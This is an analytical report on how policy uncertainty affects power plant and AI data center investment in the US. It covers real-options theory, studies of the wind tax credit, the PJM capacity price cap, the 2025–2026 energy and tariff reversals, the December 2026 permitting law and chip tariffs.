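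But most developers who order a large turbine now would never receive the capped price, because the cap ends with the auction for 2029/2030 and their plants wouldn't open until about 2032. They worry that governors will extend the cap again. The $175 floor offers some reassurance, since it is six times the 2024/2025 price, but it expires with the cap. Lenders value a 15-year commitment more than a high price that lasts a year and may lead to another cap. The procurement could also make the regular auction less attractive, because developers might hold back projects in the hope of a better deal in the next procurement.

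A higher capacity price would do little to slow demand from data centers, though households would notice it much more. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity costs a data center that runs constantly about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or less than 2 cents an hour for each H100. At $555, it would cost about 3 cents an hour for each H100, which is still very little compared with the price of renting the chip.

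In the short run, a higher price would mostly go to existing plants, so the cap looks like a good deal for customers. Keeping it for many years would be riskier unless long-term contracts pay for new plants. PJM scheduled the last auction under the current cap for December 2026. After that, prices could rise to about $550 under its regular demand curve.

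## Why unstable policy delays investment

A developer who wants to build a gas plant in PJM doesn't know whether PJM will propose, and FERC approve, another extension of the cap on capacity prices. The decision could greatly change the plant's income, and the developer may learn the outcome within a year or two. Such policy uncertainty, or doubt about which rules will apply during the life of an investment, can delay a plant that would be profitable on average, though some kinds of uncertainty make developers build sooner.

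### The value of waiting

A power plant has few other uses, so a developer who regrets building one can't recover most of the money. Economists call this kind of investment irreversible. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, compared the right to build such a project to a stock option. The investor can build now or wait, and building gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

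Suppose a plant costs 100. It will be worth 130 under good policy, which has a probability of 0.6, or 60 under bad policy. Building now is worth:

0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 60 − 100 = 2

If the developer will know the policy in a year, waiting makes it possible to build only in the good case. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth:

0.6 × (130 − 100) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 16

So the developer waits, even though building now would make a small profit on average.

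Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. An investor should commit only if delay costs more than the probability of a mistake multiplied by its size. Here a mistake has a probability of 0.4 and would cost 40, so the expected loss is 16. Delay costs only 1.6, because the developer receives the good-case profit a year late, so the developer should wait.

Raising the plant's value under good policy has little effect on this choice. If that value were 150 instead of 130, building now would be worth 14 and waiting 27, so the developer would still wait. But if a contract or government guarantee ensured that the plant would be worth at least 96, the developer would build at once. A government that wants early construction may therefore achieve more by limiting losses than by offering larger rewards.

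In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel simulated projects whose costs and benefits both keep changing. They found that under fairly ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* developed these ideas into a book on how companies decide when to invest.

Waiting helps only if the investor will learn something. If the developer in the example expected to learn nothing new in the next year, waiting would reduce the value of the profit from 2 to 1.8, so building now would be better. Bernanke concluded that uncertainty that won't be resolved soon doesn't affect the decision. A court ruling due next spring is therefore a better reason to wait than a general belief that federal policy often changes.

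Bernanke also described a country that imports energy and doesn't know how long a cartel of exporters will last. Its investors can buy equipment that uses a lot of energy or equipment that saves it, but can't convert one into the other afterward. Investment can collapse until they know more, even though either kind of equipment looks better than leaving the money idle. An American developer who can't tell whether federal policy will favor gas or solar has a similar reason to delay ordering either.

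Delayed projects may still go ahead later. Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty* models a company that stops investing until the government settles a tax change, then builds the projects it had put off, which creates a temporary boom. A boom in gas plants would be hard now because turbine makers have already sold most of their output for years ahead.

### Uncertain policy and bad policy

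If the plant in the example were certain to be worth 60, nobody would build it, and waiting would have no value. If it were certain to be worth 102, the average of the two outcomes, the developer would build it now. The developer waits only because the plant's value is uncertain.

In practice, a threatened rule usually makes the average outcome worse as well as widening the range of outcomes. That makes it hard to tell how much of a fall in investment comes from uncertainty and how much from the expectation of worse policy. Ending the uncertainty doesn't always help, because if the government chose the bad policy, the developer would stop waiting and cancel the plant.

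A lasting risk of reversal can discourage investment even when there is nothing to gain by waiting. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, studied investors who move capital in response to an economic reform. They pay to enter an industry, and again to leave if the government reverses the reform. The extra return they need each year is:

extra return = entry cost × discount rate + chance of reversal × (entry cost + exit cost)

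If the entry and exit costs together equal 75% of the capital, a 10% annual chance that the reform will be reversed adds 7.5 percentage points to the required return. A reform that raises returns by 10 points and replaces a bad but stable policy would therefore reduce the incentive to invest if investors put the annual chance of reversal above 13.3%.

A power plant can't move to another industry, so its owner is more likely to keep running it for less money. For that case, Rodrik's formula for the extra income needed, as a share of what the reversal would take away each year, is:

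chance of reversal ÷ (chance of reversal + discount rate)

With a 10% chance and a 7% discount rate, the share is 59%. This figure is probably too high for American energy policy, because Rodrik assumes that the old policy returns permanently, but a later Congress or president may reverse it again.

Rodrik also shows how doubts about a policy can become self-fulfilling. If investors expect a reform to fail, they hold back, and a reform that attracts little investment is less likely to last.

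### Why an AI company may build while a power developer waits

So far, delay has cost the developer nothing except a year's interest. Suppose the plant also loses value because it opens late. At a loss of 26 in the good case, waiting is worth about the same as building now:

0.6 × (130 − 26 − 100) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 2

If a year's delay costs any more than that, building now is the better choice.

An AI data center can easily lose that much. A site with 100,000 H100s that opens a year late loses about $2.1 billion of computing, or $1.4 billion if the company can postpone buying the chips. The chips and their servers cost about $3.5 billion. Assuming the building and power supply cost another $2 billion, the loss is 25–38% of the total investment. Bad energy policy is also less of a risk for AI companies, because electricity is a small part of their costs and they can move chips to another site.

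A power plant that opens a year late usually earns most of the same income a year later. Its value also depends much more on policy, including capacity prices, emissions rules and tax credits, than an AI company's does. Uncertainty about policy can therefore stop a power developer from building while having little effect on the AI company that needs the electricity.

Waiting is risky for power developers because some delayed plants never get built. *Sequential Investment Under Uncertainty* (Fleten and Ullrich, 2025) tracked proposed plants in PJM and found that the longer a plant stayed in planning, the less likely it was to reach construction and the more likely its developer was to cancel it. Delay may not be the cause, since weak projects may also take longer to plan. Higher capacity prices moved more plants from planning into construction without increasing cancellations.

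Developers can also pay to keep the option of building later. Suppose the developer in the example will lose the chance to build unless it orders a turbine or reserves a manufacturing slot now. Ordering now is worth 2, while a reservation would preserve a choice worth 16, so the developer should be willing to pay up to about 14 for the reservation. This is one reason not to count every reserved turbine as a plant that someone will build.

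Rivalry weakens the case for waiting because a competitor may take the customer, the site or the place in the queue. In the example, the developer would need an 88% chance of losing the project by waiting before it was better to build now. If the plant were worth 80 under bad policy instead of 60, a 39% chance would be enough. Rivalry is therefore most likely to matter for projects that are already fairly attractive. Rivalry is especially strong among AI companies, which can lose customers if a competitor releases a better model first.

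Waiting can also be valuable when deciding whether to close a plant. An owner who shuts a coal plant may not be able to reopen it, and so has a reason to keep it running until the rules are clear. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2025) studied such decisions in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* by estimating what coal plant owners believed about future enforcement of federal limits on toxic air pollution.

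### Deadlines that pull investment forward

Uncertainty can speed up investment when building early secures the current rules. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) compared tax policy that changes continuously with tax policy that changes in sudden jumps. They found that when policy changes in jumps, more uncertainty can lead companies to invest sooner, because the chance of a change reduces the gain from waiting.

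Suppose a plant built this year is guaranteed a tax credit and earns a profit of 30. A plant built next year would have better equipment and earn 40, but only if Congress renews the credit. Without the credit, it wouldn't be worth building. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth 40 ÷ 1.1, or about 36, if renewal is certain, so the developer waits. If the chance of renewal is 30%, waiting is worth only about 11, so the developer builds now.

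Developers tend to delay building when a policy change would hurt existing plants, and to build sooner when it would hurt only plants built after the change.

### The wind tax credit

The federal production tax credit pays wind farm owners for each unit of electricity they generate in their first ten years. Congress created it in 1992 and then repeatedly renewed it for only a year or two, often after it had expired. To qualify, a wind farm originally had to start operating before the expiration date. Renewals usually covered the gap retroactively, but developers couldn't be sure they would.

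Barradale argued in *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* that uncertainty about a federal tax credit stopped wind projects by preventing developers and utilities from agreeing on a price. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the credit is worth 2 cents. With the credit, a developer can sell power for 3 cents. If the credit is gone for good, the developer needs 5 cents, and a utility that values wind power highly enough will pay it. But if the credit may return, lenders assume it won't, so the developer still needs 5 cents. The utility won't pay more than 3 because it doesn't want the developer to keep the credit as a windfall, so they don't sign a contract until Congress decides.

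Barradale reports that utilities avoided contracts with two prices, one with the credit and one without, even though such contracts would seem to solve this problem. They did so partly because they didn't want regulators or Congress to see what they would do without the credit. In 2005, one utility did ask each developer for both prices, and the bids differed by exactly the value of the credit. This supports the view that utilities received most of the benefit and so had a reason to wait.

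Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences. About 3,800 received the invitation in May 2006, and 8–9% answered most questions. Only 8.7% of those who answered thought that permanently ending the credit would stop all new projects. On average, respondents expected a third as many new projects without the credit as with it.

Barradale's conclusion that the swings in investment had nothing to do with the underlying economics of wind is stronger than the survey supports, because a two-thirds fall in projects would still be a collapse. The answers are also opinions about a hypothetical case, from a small share of the people invited. Metcalf found in *Investment in Energy Infrastructure and the Tax Code* that wind investment responds strongly to the level of tax support. A 1% rise in the cost of capital, after taxes and credits, reduced investment by 1–2%. Both uncertainty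 and the loss of the credit probably contributed to the years of low investment.

Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, examined the rush to build before a deadline. In Chen's model, each developer with a grid connection agreement decides every year whether to build or wait for better turbines. Chen estimated normal construction costs from a later period, when the government had promised support through 2019 and relaxed its deadlines, assuming that developers then saw renewal as certain. If developers built more in an earlier deadline year than those costs would predict, Chen attributed the difference to fear that the credit would end.

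Chen estimated with this method that developers deciding in 2011 saw only about a 30% chance of renewal, and then estimated what they would have done if they had been sure of renewal.

| Outcome | Change if renewal had been certain |
|---|---|
| New wind projects in 2011 | Down 52.7% |
| New projects per year, 2012–2018 | Up 24.1% on average |
| Total projects over 11 years | About the same |
| Total capacity | Up 6.3% |
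| Total electricity output | Up 8.7% |
| Net benefit to society | Up $5.9 billion, or 28.9% |

The projects whose timing changed would have opened an average of 3.56 years later and used better turbines. Chen estimates that if renewal had been certain, the government could have cut the subsidy by about 9% without reducing the net benefit to society.

Most of the harm came from developers underestimating how much support they would get, rather than from not knowing whether support would be renewed. When Chen kept the average chance of renewal the same but told developers the outcome before they had to decide, society recovered only 14% of the loss. Underestimation caused the other 86%.

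These estimates assume that construction costs changed smoothly from one policy period to the next, apart from the factors in the model. If something else made 2011 an unusually good year to build, the estimated effect of fear about the credit would wrongly include it. Chen's results are still stronger evidence than a simple comparison of good and bad years, because they account for better turbines and changing demand from utilities.

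### Measuring uncertainty from newspapers

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced an economy-wide index of policy uncertainty based on how often newspaper articles mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. People read 12,000 articles to check the method. The index rises around close presidential elections, wars and budget disputes. Using data on individual companies, Baker and colleagues found that higher uncertainty went with lower investment and employment in industries that depend heavily on policy.

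The Cato Institute's *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* also estimates that a rise in the index as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 tends to be followed by national falls of about 6% in gross investment and 0.35% in employment. This is a forecast based on past patterns, so bad economic news could be causing both the uncertainty and the fall in investment. The company data are better evidence of cause and effect because they compare companies with different exposure to government at the same time. But they mainly cover companies that sell to the government, and they provide little information about the size of the effect on the whole economy.

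The overall index in Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States* fell from 267 in March 2026 to 212 in April. A value of 100 is roughly the average before 2010. Their separate index for trade policy, reported in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, reached 1,632 in May and was 1,401 in September. These indexes measure how much newspapers write about uncertainty, so a trade index 14 times its old average doesn't mean that companies are 14 times less sure about tariffs.

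Studies of trade policy have also linked uncertainty to investment. Caldara and colleagues (2020), in *The Economic Effects of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty using newspapers, companies' earnings calls and tariff rates, and estimated that its increase in 2018 reduced US investment by roughly 1–2%. Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, studied China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Before then, the United States could have ended China's low tariffs at an annual review. Handley and Limão attribute over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005 to the end of this threat. This is unusually good evidence because the tariffs themselves changed little. However, the end of the threat gave exporters a lower expected tariff as well as more certainty.

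Researchers have found a similar pattern for climate policy. James Stock, Diego Känzig and colleagues built a measure of uncertainty about climate policy from 7.87 million news articles, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* reports that investment and output fall and prices rise when this uncertainty increases.

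### The 2025 forecast of a freeze

New tariffs in early 2025 tested whether uncertainty would stop AI companies from building. In *Here's why tariff shock could hit AI's data center boom* (Goldman, April 7, 2025), Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, told Fortune that tariff uncertainty would probably freeze most AI data center investment, including Stargate, in the short term. Companies didn't know, for example, whether the exemption for chips covered chips already installed in servers. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group, a research firm, disagreed and considered data centers among the investments least likely to suffer.

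Data center investment showed some signs of slowing. Microsoft had paused some construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio, and Amazon had reportedly slowed its leasing, according to Marketplace's *Doubts rise about AI data center investment amid economic uncertainty* (2025). Neither company publicly blamed tariffs. Marketplace put the biggest technology companies' planned spending for 2025 at $320 billion.

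Investment did not freeze in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each reported more capital spending in the second quarter than in the first, and together spent roughly $400 billion over the year. These totals include some projects unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but construction also continued at the largest AI sites, including New Carlisle and Abilene.

The costs help explain why. In March, a Wood Mackenzie analyst estimated that the tariffs imposed by then would raise transformer prices by 8–9% and circuit breaker prices by 3–4% (Niquette, 2025, *Trump loves AI but his tariffs ramp up costs for data centers*). An analyst in Goldman's article estimated that parts other than chips make up at least a quarter to a third of a data center's cost. If tariffs raised the price of those parts by 20–30%, the whole project would cost about 5–10% more, which is much less than a company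 could lose by opening a year late. The government also exempted servers from the main new tariffs within days of Bickley's forecast.

Higher spending doesn't prove that uncertainty had no effect, because companies might have spent even more without it. Some of the money also went to projects that had started before April and would have been expensive to stop.

Wind developers cut back much more. Their orders for new turbines fell by 50% in the first half of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US Q1 wind installations increase 91% YOY* (2025). They installed 91% more capacity in the first quarter than a year earlier, but only because of decisions made before then. Wood Mackenzie attributed the fall in orders to tariffs and policy uncertainty. That fits the theory, since a wind developer depends more on policy than an AI company and usually loses less by waiting. But wind developers also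 had good reason to expect less government support, so uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

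## Federal reversals on energy, tariffs and tax

The wind developers who cut their orders in early 2025 already faced new tariffs and a freeze on federal permits. In July they also lost a tax credit they had expected to last into the 2030s. These changes affect AI companies indirectly, through the supply and price of electricity. Tariffs on chips and servers would affect them much more directly, but the government has so far exempted most of what they import.

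### The early end of the wind and solar credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to developers of low-carbon power. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, ended them early for wind and solar. Good (2025) reported for S&P Global that developers who begin construction by July 4, 2026 keep the full credit if the project enters service within four years. Projects started later must enter service by the end of 2027. The credit for a solar farm is usually 30% of its cost, so a developer who misses both dates on a $1 billion project loses about $300 million. Batteries, nuclear and geothermal plants remain eligible.

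It was also unclear what counted as beginning construction. Developers had long been able to qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) removed that option for most projects in August 2025, and a federal judge restored it on June 6, 2026, four weeks before the deadline. In *Trump's War on Solar & Wind*, a timeline for the center-left think tank Third Way, Gibbs (2026) expected the administration to appeal. Developers who relied on the 5% test in those four weeks may not know for some time whether their projects qualify for the credits.

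Announcements of new power projects rose before the deadline, as theory predicts. Buyers and lenders lost interest in projects that couldn't open within two years, and smaller developers tried to sell the ones they couldn't afford to start.

The administration considers wind and solar unreliable and too dependent on foreign suppliers. In *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) argue that subsidized wind and solar also pushed down wholesale electricity prices and helped drive nuclear plants out of business. The concern about reliability has some merit for solar alone, but less for solar with batteries.

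### Permits and stop-work orders

In January 2025, Trump paused federal approvals for wind farms. That July, the Interior Department began sending wind and solar applications to the secretary's office for review, which in practice stopped most of them.

Federal permitting could also hold up projects on private land. The solar developer Arevon had no projects on public land, but its chief executive told Good that a power line crossing a stream could still need federal clearance. Developers used to get such clearances online almost automatically, until the government shut down the websites. Wind farms also need the Pentagon to check that their turbines won't interfere with military sites. By March 2026, stalled Pentagon reviews were holding up about 250 onshore projects with nearly 30 GW of capacity, according to the trade group American Clean Power.

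On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department ordered work to stop on all five wind farms under construction off the East Coast, with a combined capacity of 5.8 GW. It cited a Defense Department report on radar interference, although all five had passed national security reviews before construction. Federal judges let every project resume within six weeks. The details below come from Gibbs.

| Wind farm | Share complete | Court let work resume | Reported cost of the stop |
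|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 87% | January 12 | $1.44 million a day |
| Empire Wind | About 60% | January 15 | Not given; an earlier stop cost $200 million |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Not given | January 16 | $228 million in total |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 95% | January 27 | $2 million a day |
| Sunrise Wind | 45% | February 2 | Not given |

The Virginia project matters most for data centers. Dominion, the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia, is building it, and at 2.6 GW it is the largest of the five.

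The Interior Department then began paying companies to give up leases for offshore wind farms they hadn't started building. Agreements made between March and June 2026 cost about $2.6 billion. TotalEnergies, for example, got back $928 million on condition that it invest the money in oil and gas. Developers can't easily reverse these losses in court, because they gave up their leases voluntarily.

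Courts also ruled against the limits on onshore projects. A judge struck down the wind pause in December 2025, and the administration dropped its appeal the following June. In April 2026, another judge blocked five policies, including the Interior Department's special reviews, that had put an estimated 57.2 GW of projects at risk. In August, a third judge ordered the Pentagon to resume its wind reviews, according to Wald's *One year after OBBBA, clean energy projects withstand (for now) federal headwinds* (2026).

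The court ruling against the wind pause didn't immediately lead to a permit. Three months later, the Bureau of Land Management had only one wind farm left on its list of active projects. The Interior Department was more willing to advance solar power and had restarted reviews of at least 20 large solar projects in February.

### Support for coal, gas and nuclear power

The administration has repealed several pollution rules for power plants, including limits on greenhouse gases and toxic emissions. It has also used emergency orders to keep some coal plants open past their planned closing dates, starting with the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan in May 2025. It argues mainly that the grid needs plants that can run at any hour.

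*Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026), a study published by an energy research center at MIT, compares current policy with the policies in place before Trump returned to office. In the model, more than 100 GW of coal capacity is still open in 2030 under current policy, compared with about 60 GW under the earlier policies. If PJM's 84% credit for coal applied nationally, the extra 40 GW would provide about 34 GW of dependable capacity. The net gain is smaller because, under the earlier policies, developers would have built some new gas plants to replace the lost coal.

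Keeping old coal plants open could therefore help data centers in the hours when power is scarcest, but it would also increase pollution. Bermel estimates that current policy, including the loss of the wind and solar credits, would add 2.8 gigatons of greenhouse gas emissions through 2035.

Because turbines are sold out, federal support can't do much to speed up new gas plants, and the model allows no unplanned ones through 2029. Nuclear developers kept their tax credits, and the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion in November 2025 to restart its reactor at Three Mile Island.

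### Cancellations beside record construction

E2, a business group that tracks clean energy projects, counted 38 solar, wind and battery projects canceled in the first quarter of 2026. They had 8 GW of planned capacity and would have cost $13 billion. In the same quarter, developers installed 7.8 GW of solar and 9.7 gigawatt-hours of storage, according to the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA). The storage figure was a first-quarter record, and solar and batteries together made up 91% of new generating capacity.

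These figures are compatible because most plants that opened in early 2026 got their permits and financing before the policy changed. Bermel expects frozen permits and canceled investments to have their main effect three to five years later, when the missing projects would have opened. The new solar also adds little at peak times, since its 7.8 GW would count as only about 1 GW under PJM's method.

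The Clean Investment Monitor, run by the research firm Rhodium Group and MIT, recorded $277 billion of clean investment in 2025, the most in any year. But fourth-quarter investment was 11% lower than a year earlier, the first year-on-year fall since the tracker began, according to Heatmap's *Trump’s One Big Beautiful Blow to the EV Supply Chain*. Of the $29 billion of cancellations the tracker has recorded since 2018, $23 billion came in 2025. Electric cars and their factories account for much of the decline, so these totals are a poor guide to power supply.

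The BlueGreen Alliance gives a larger figure, estimating that federal policies had led companies to cancel or delay nearly $83 billion of projects since 2025. The total includes delayed projects, which may still open. American Clean Power counted 6.4 GW of projects that missed their planned opening dates in the first quarter of 2026, on top of a backlog of 53 GW. Wald acknowledges that slow permits, equipment shortages and grid queues were already causing some of these delays before 2025.

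### How much the credits matter

Bermel also calculated how many years current policy would delay clean power compared with the earlier policies. From 2025 to 2035, the average delay is about 2.5 years for solar and storage and 11.5 years for onshore wind, so restoring the credits would recover only about 2.5 years of solar and storage deployment. Bermel argues that Congress should prioritize permits and transmission, because they limit how fast developers can build with or without the credits.

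This conclusion partly follows from how the model works. The model caps yearly construction of renewable power at the same level in both scenarios, so the credits can't raise the cap. It also leaves out the recent surge in electricity demand, which could make unsubsidized projects more profitable.

Bermel finds that 74% of the expected growth in clean capacity survives. This figure measures growth from 2021, so it includes plants built before the law changed, and Bermel notes that starting from 2025 would lower it. Gibbs cites a forecast of a 53–59% loss in clean power over ten years, about twice the 26% loss implied by Bermel's figure.

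A 2.5-year lag may be modest for a transition that will take decades, but many data centers take less time to build. Data centers wouldn't always have to wait for the missing solar plants, because utilities would often supply them with dirtier power by running existing gas and coal plants more.

### The December 2026 permitting law

On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the largest change to federal permitting in decades. It passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176, with most Democrats opposed. CONTRACTOR's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* describes its main rules:

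- In most cases, agencies must decide whether to approve a project within 120 days of finishing its review.
- Opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits against an approval.
- Agencies generally can't revoke, suspend or substantially change a permit already in effect. Exceptions include fraud, violations of law and immediate threats to health, safety or the environment.
- FERC must revise transmission pricing so that data centers pay for their share of the grid and the extra costs of serving them.

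The limit on revoking permits is the most direct response to the stop-work orders. It reduces the chance that a developer spends most of a project's budget and then loses the right to finish, so developers should gain less by waiting. But a future administration could still try to use the exceptions, and courts will have to decide how broad they are.

The rule also protects fossil fuel projects. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, fears that the administration will approve many of them over the next two years while doing little for clean energy, according to KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Other critics object that the law weakens environmental reviews and gives the public and Native American tribes less say. Its supporters accept some of that risk because investors have little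 use for a permit that only one party will honor.

Wind may not benefit soon. Trump said in November, "I will not approve wind turbines." But Democratic Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a sponsor, said the administration had acknowledged that the law covers around 200 wind farms awaiting Pentagon clearance, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects*. Another sponsor, Martin Heinrich, said the administration had moved forward on 41 wind projects with over 13 GW of capacity before the bill passed. Many of these projects may still have lost their tax credits, because the July deadline for starting construction passed while they waited.

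The administration says the law will release $1.5 trillion of energy investment now held up by permits. SEIA, whose members build solar plants, predicts that wind and solar will supply 37.4% of US electricity in 2035 under the law, compared with 19.6% under the old permitting system. Both forecasts come from supporters of the law. The 19.6% figure looks pessimistic, since wind and solar already supplied about 17% in 2024 and developers are still adding a lot of solar.

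The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under earlier policy (cited in Utah Public Radio, *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms*, 2026). The extra $3.5 billion a year is less than 1% of what the four largest technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025, so it is unlikely to deter them if they get connected sooner.

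### Which tariffs apply to data centers

Most of the tariffs still in force on data center equipment rest on Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. Tariffs on steel and aluminum rose to 50% in 2025, and a 50% tariff on copper products followed that August. In April 2026, the administration excluded server racks and circuit boards that carry GPUs from the metal tariffs. Developers still pay more for structural steel and some cooling equipment, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*.

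The metal tariffs also raise the cost of transformers. Domestic factories meet only about 20% of demand, and even their transformers cost more because the special steel in the cores faces the 50% tariff. In 2025, CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* estimated that current and proposed tariffs would add $75–100 billion to AI infrastructure costs over five years. That estimate is out of date because the Supreme Court struck down many of the other 2025 tariffs in February 2026.

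A 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X, took effect on January 15, 2026. It exempts chips for US data centers above 100 MW. Largely because of this exemption, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost free of the tariff in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The 96 MW site that Emerald AI and Nvidia plan in Virginia would apparently be too small to qualify.

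The Commerce Department was due to update the president on data center chips by July 1 but still hadn't published an update in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). By then the administration was also considering a wider tariff that could cover whole servers.

| Tariff | Effect on data centers | Status in early December 2026 |
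|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminum, 50% | Raises the cost of buildings and some equipment; server racks exempt | In force |
| Copper products, 50% | Raises the cost of some wiring; refined copper exempt | In force; review of refined copper due January 2027 |
| Certain advanced chips, 25% | Exempt for data centers above 100 MW | In force; exemption under review |
| Wider chip and server tariff | Could cover most of the cost of a data center | No rate announced |
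| New tariffs on goods from 14 economies, up to 15–35% | Servers and chips mostly exempt; lithium-ion batteries not exempt | Proposed in November; final decision due by March 11, 2027 |

Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* describes the newest proposal, which is based on Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Technology from China would face an extra tariff of up to 10%. Batteries would not be exempt, which could matter more for data centers that rely on solar power.

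The administration argues that relying on foreign chips is a security risk, since the United States makes only about 10% of the chips it uses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would be exempt from the wider tariff. The exemption would give foreign chipmakers a reason to build American factories. However, CSIS expects US factories to supply at most about 30% of advanced processors by 2032, so a tariff imposed now would mostly tax chips that companies have to import anyway.

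### What a wider chip tariff could cost

CSIS estimated the cost of four versions of a wider tariff. It assumes that companies will invest $2.7 trillion in US data centers by 2030 and that semiconductors account for about 54% of that. If a 100% tariff applied to all of those chips, the extra cost would be roughly:

$2.7 trillion × 0.54 × 100% ≈ $1.4 trillion

CSIS doesn't expect the administration to choose this version. The 25% column below scales down the results for a 100% tariff.

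| Version of the tariff | Extra cost at 100% | Extra cost at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All chips and products containing them | $1.44 trillion | $360 billion |
| Products containing chips, but not chips alone | About $1.15 trillion | About $290 billion |
| All chips and products, except from Taiwan | $379 billion | $95 billion |
| Companies with US factories or plans for them exempt | Little | Little |

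Exempting chips imported on their own saves only about 20%, because most chips enter the country inside servers and other products. The result depends most on whether companies can avoid the tariff by promising to invest in the United States, as Lutnick suggested they could. TSMC, Nvidia and the hyperscalers have made such promises.

The $1.44 trillion estimate is based on taxing every chip in a data center, but CSIS says that the United States imports 60% of the semiconductors it uses. Taxing only 60% of the chips would add about $860 billion. The imported share is probably higher for AI chips, which mostly come from Taiwan. The estimate for exempting Taiwan also seems to be twice what it should be. With that exemption, CSIS calculates that the tariff would apply to 15.8% of $1.2 trillion of chips, which comes to $190 billion at a 100% rate.

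The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, funded the CSIS brief and opposes the tariffs. CCIA estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on data center construction. The broadest version in the CSIS brief implies a tax of about 13%.

CCIA also says the tariff would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk from 2027 to 2031, but that is much less certain because it depends on how companies respond to higher costs. A 15.6% tax would add about $860 million to the cost of a $5.5 billion site with 100,000 H100s. Opening a year late would cost more, so most AI companies would probably pay the tax. But a company with a fixed budget would get 13–14% less capacity, and some companies might build abroad.

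### Immediate expensing

Businesses normally deduct the cost of a building from their taxable income over 39 years. The 2025 tax law lets them deduct the full cost of certain production buildings in the first year, which is called immediate expensing. Construction must begin after January 19, 2025, and before 2029, and the building must enter service after July 4, 2025, and before 2031, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *An Analysis of the Special Depreciation Allowance*.

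Suppose a company pays 21% tax and spends $1 billion on a factory. Immediate expensing saves it $210 million in the first year. Spreading the deduction over 39 years saves the same total, but at a discount rate of 7% those savings are worth about $71 million today. Expensing is therefore worth about $139 million more, or 14% of the factory's cost.

This rule covers only buildings used to make, produce or refine physical goods, and it excludes space used for software development. A data center sells computing, so its building doesn't seem to qualify. But Dorsey and Wagoner say that the rule covers data centers, and that its deadlines first caused a rush of investment and then led companies to cancel projects they couldn't finish in time. They want Congress to make the rule permanent.

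Data center owners can still expense their servers and generators under a separate, permanent rule. The benefit is a smaller share of the cost because companies would otherwise deduct this equipment over only a few years. Compared with equal deductions over five years, expensing would be worth about 4% of the cost, or $130 million on $3.5 billion of chips and servers.

The deadline for buildings matters more to the companies that supply data centers, such as makers of chips, turbines and transformers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, told the Treasury that Congress meant the rule to strengthen American industry. New US chip factories take more than three years from permitting to first production, so a company that applies for permits after 2027 could easily miss the 2031 cutoff. Extending the deadline could help relieve equipment shortages, though expensing won't remove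 manufacturers' fear of another collapse in demand.

### Controls on chip exports and AI models

In November 2026, the Commerce Department formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip exports that the department had already said it wouldn't enforce. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to several more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It aims to stop foreign adversaries from renting computing power they can't buy. The new rule could make American sites more attractive by making it harder to build data centers abroad.

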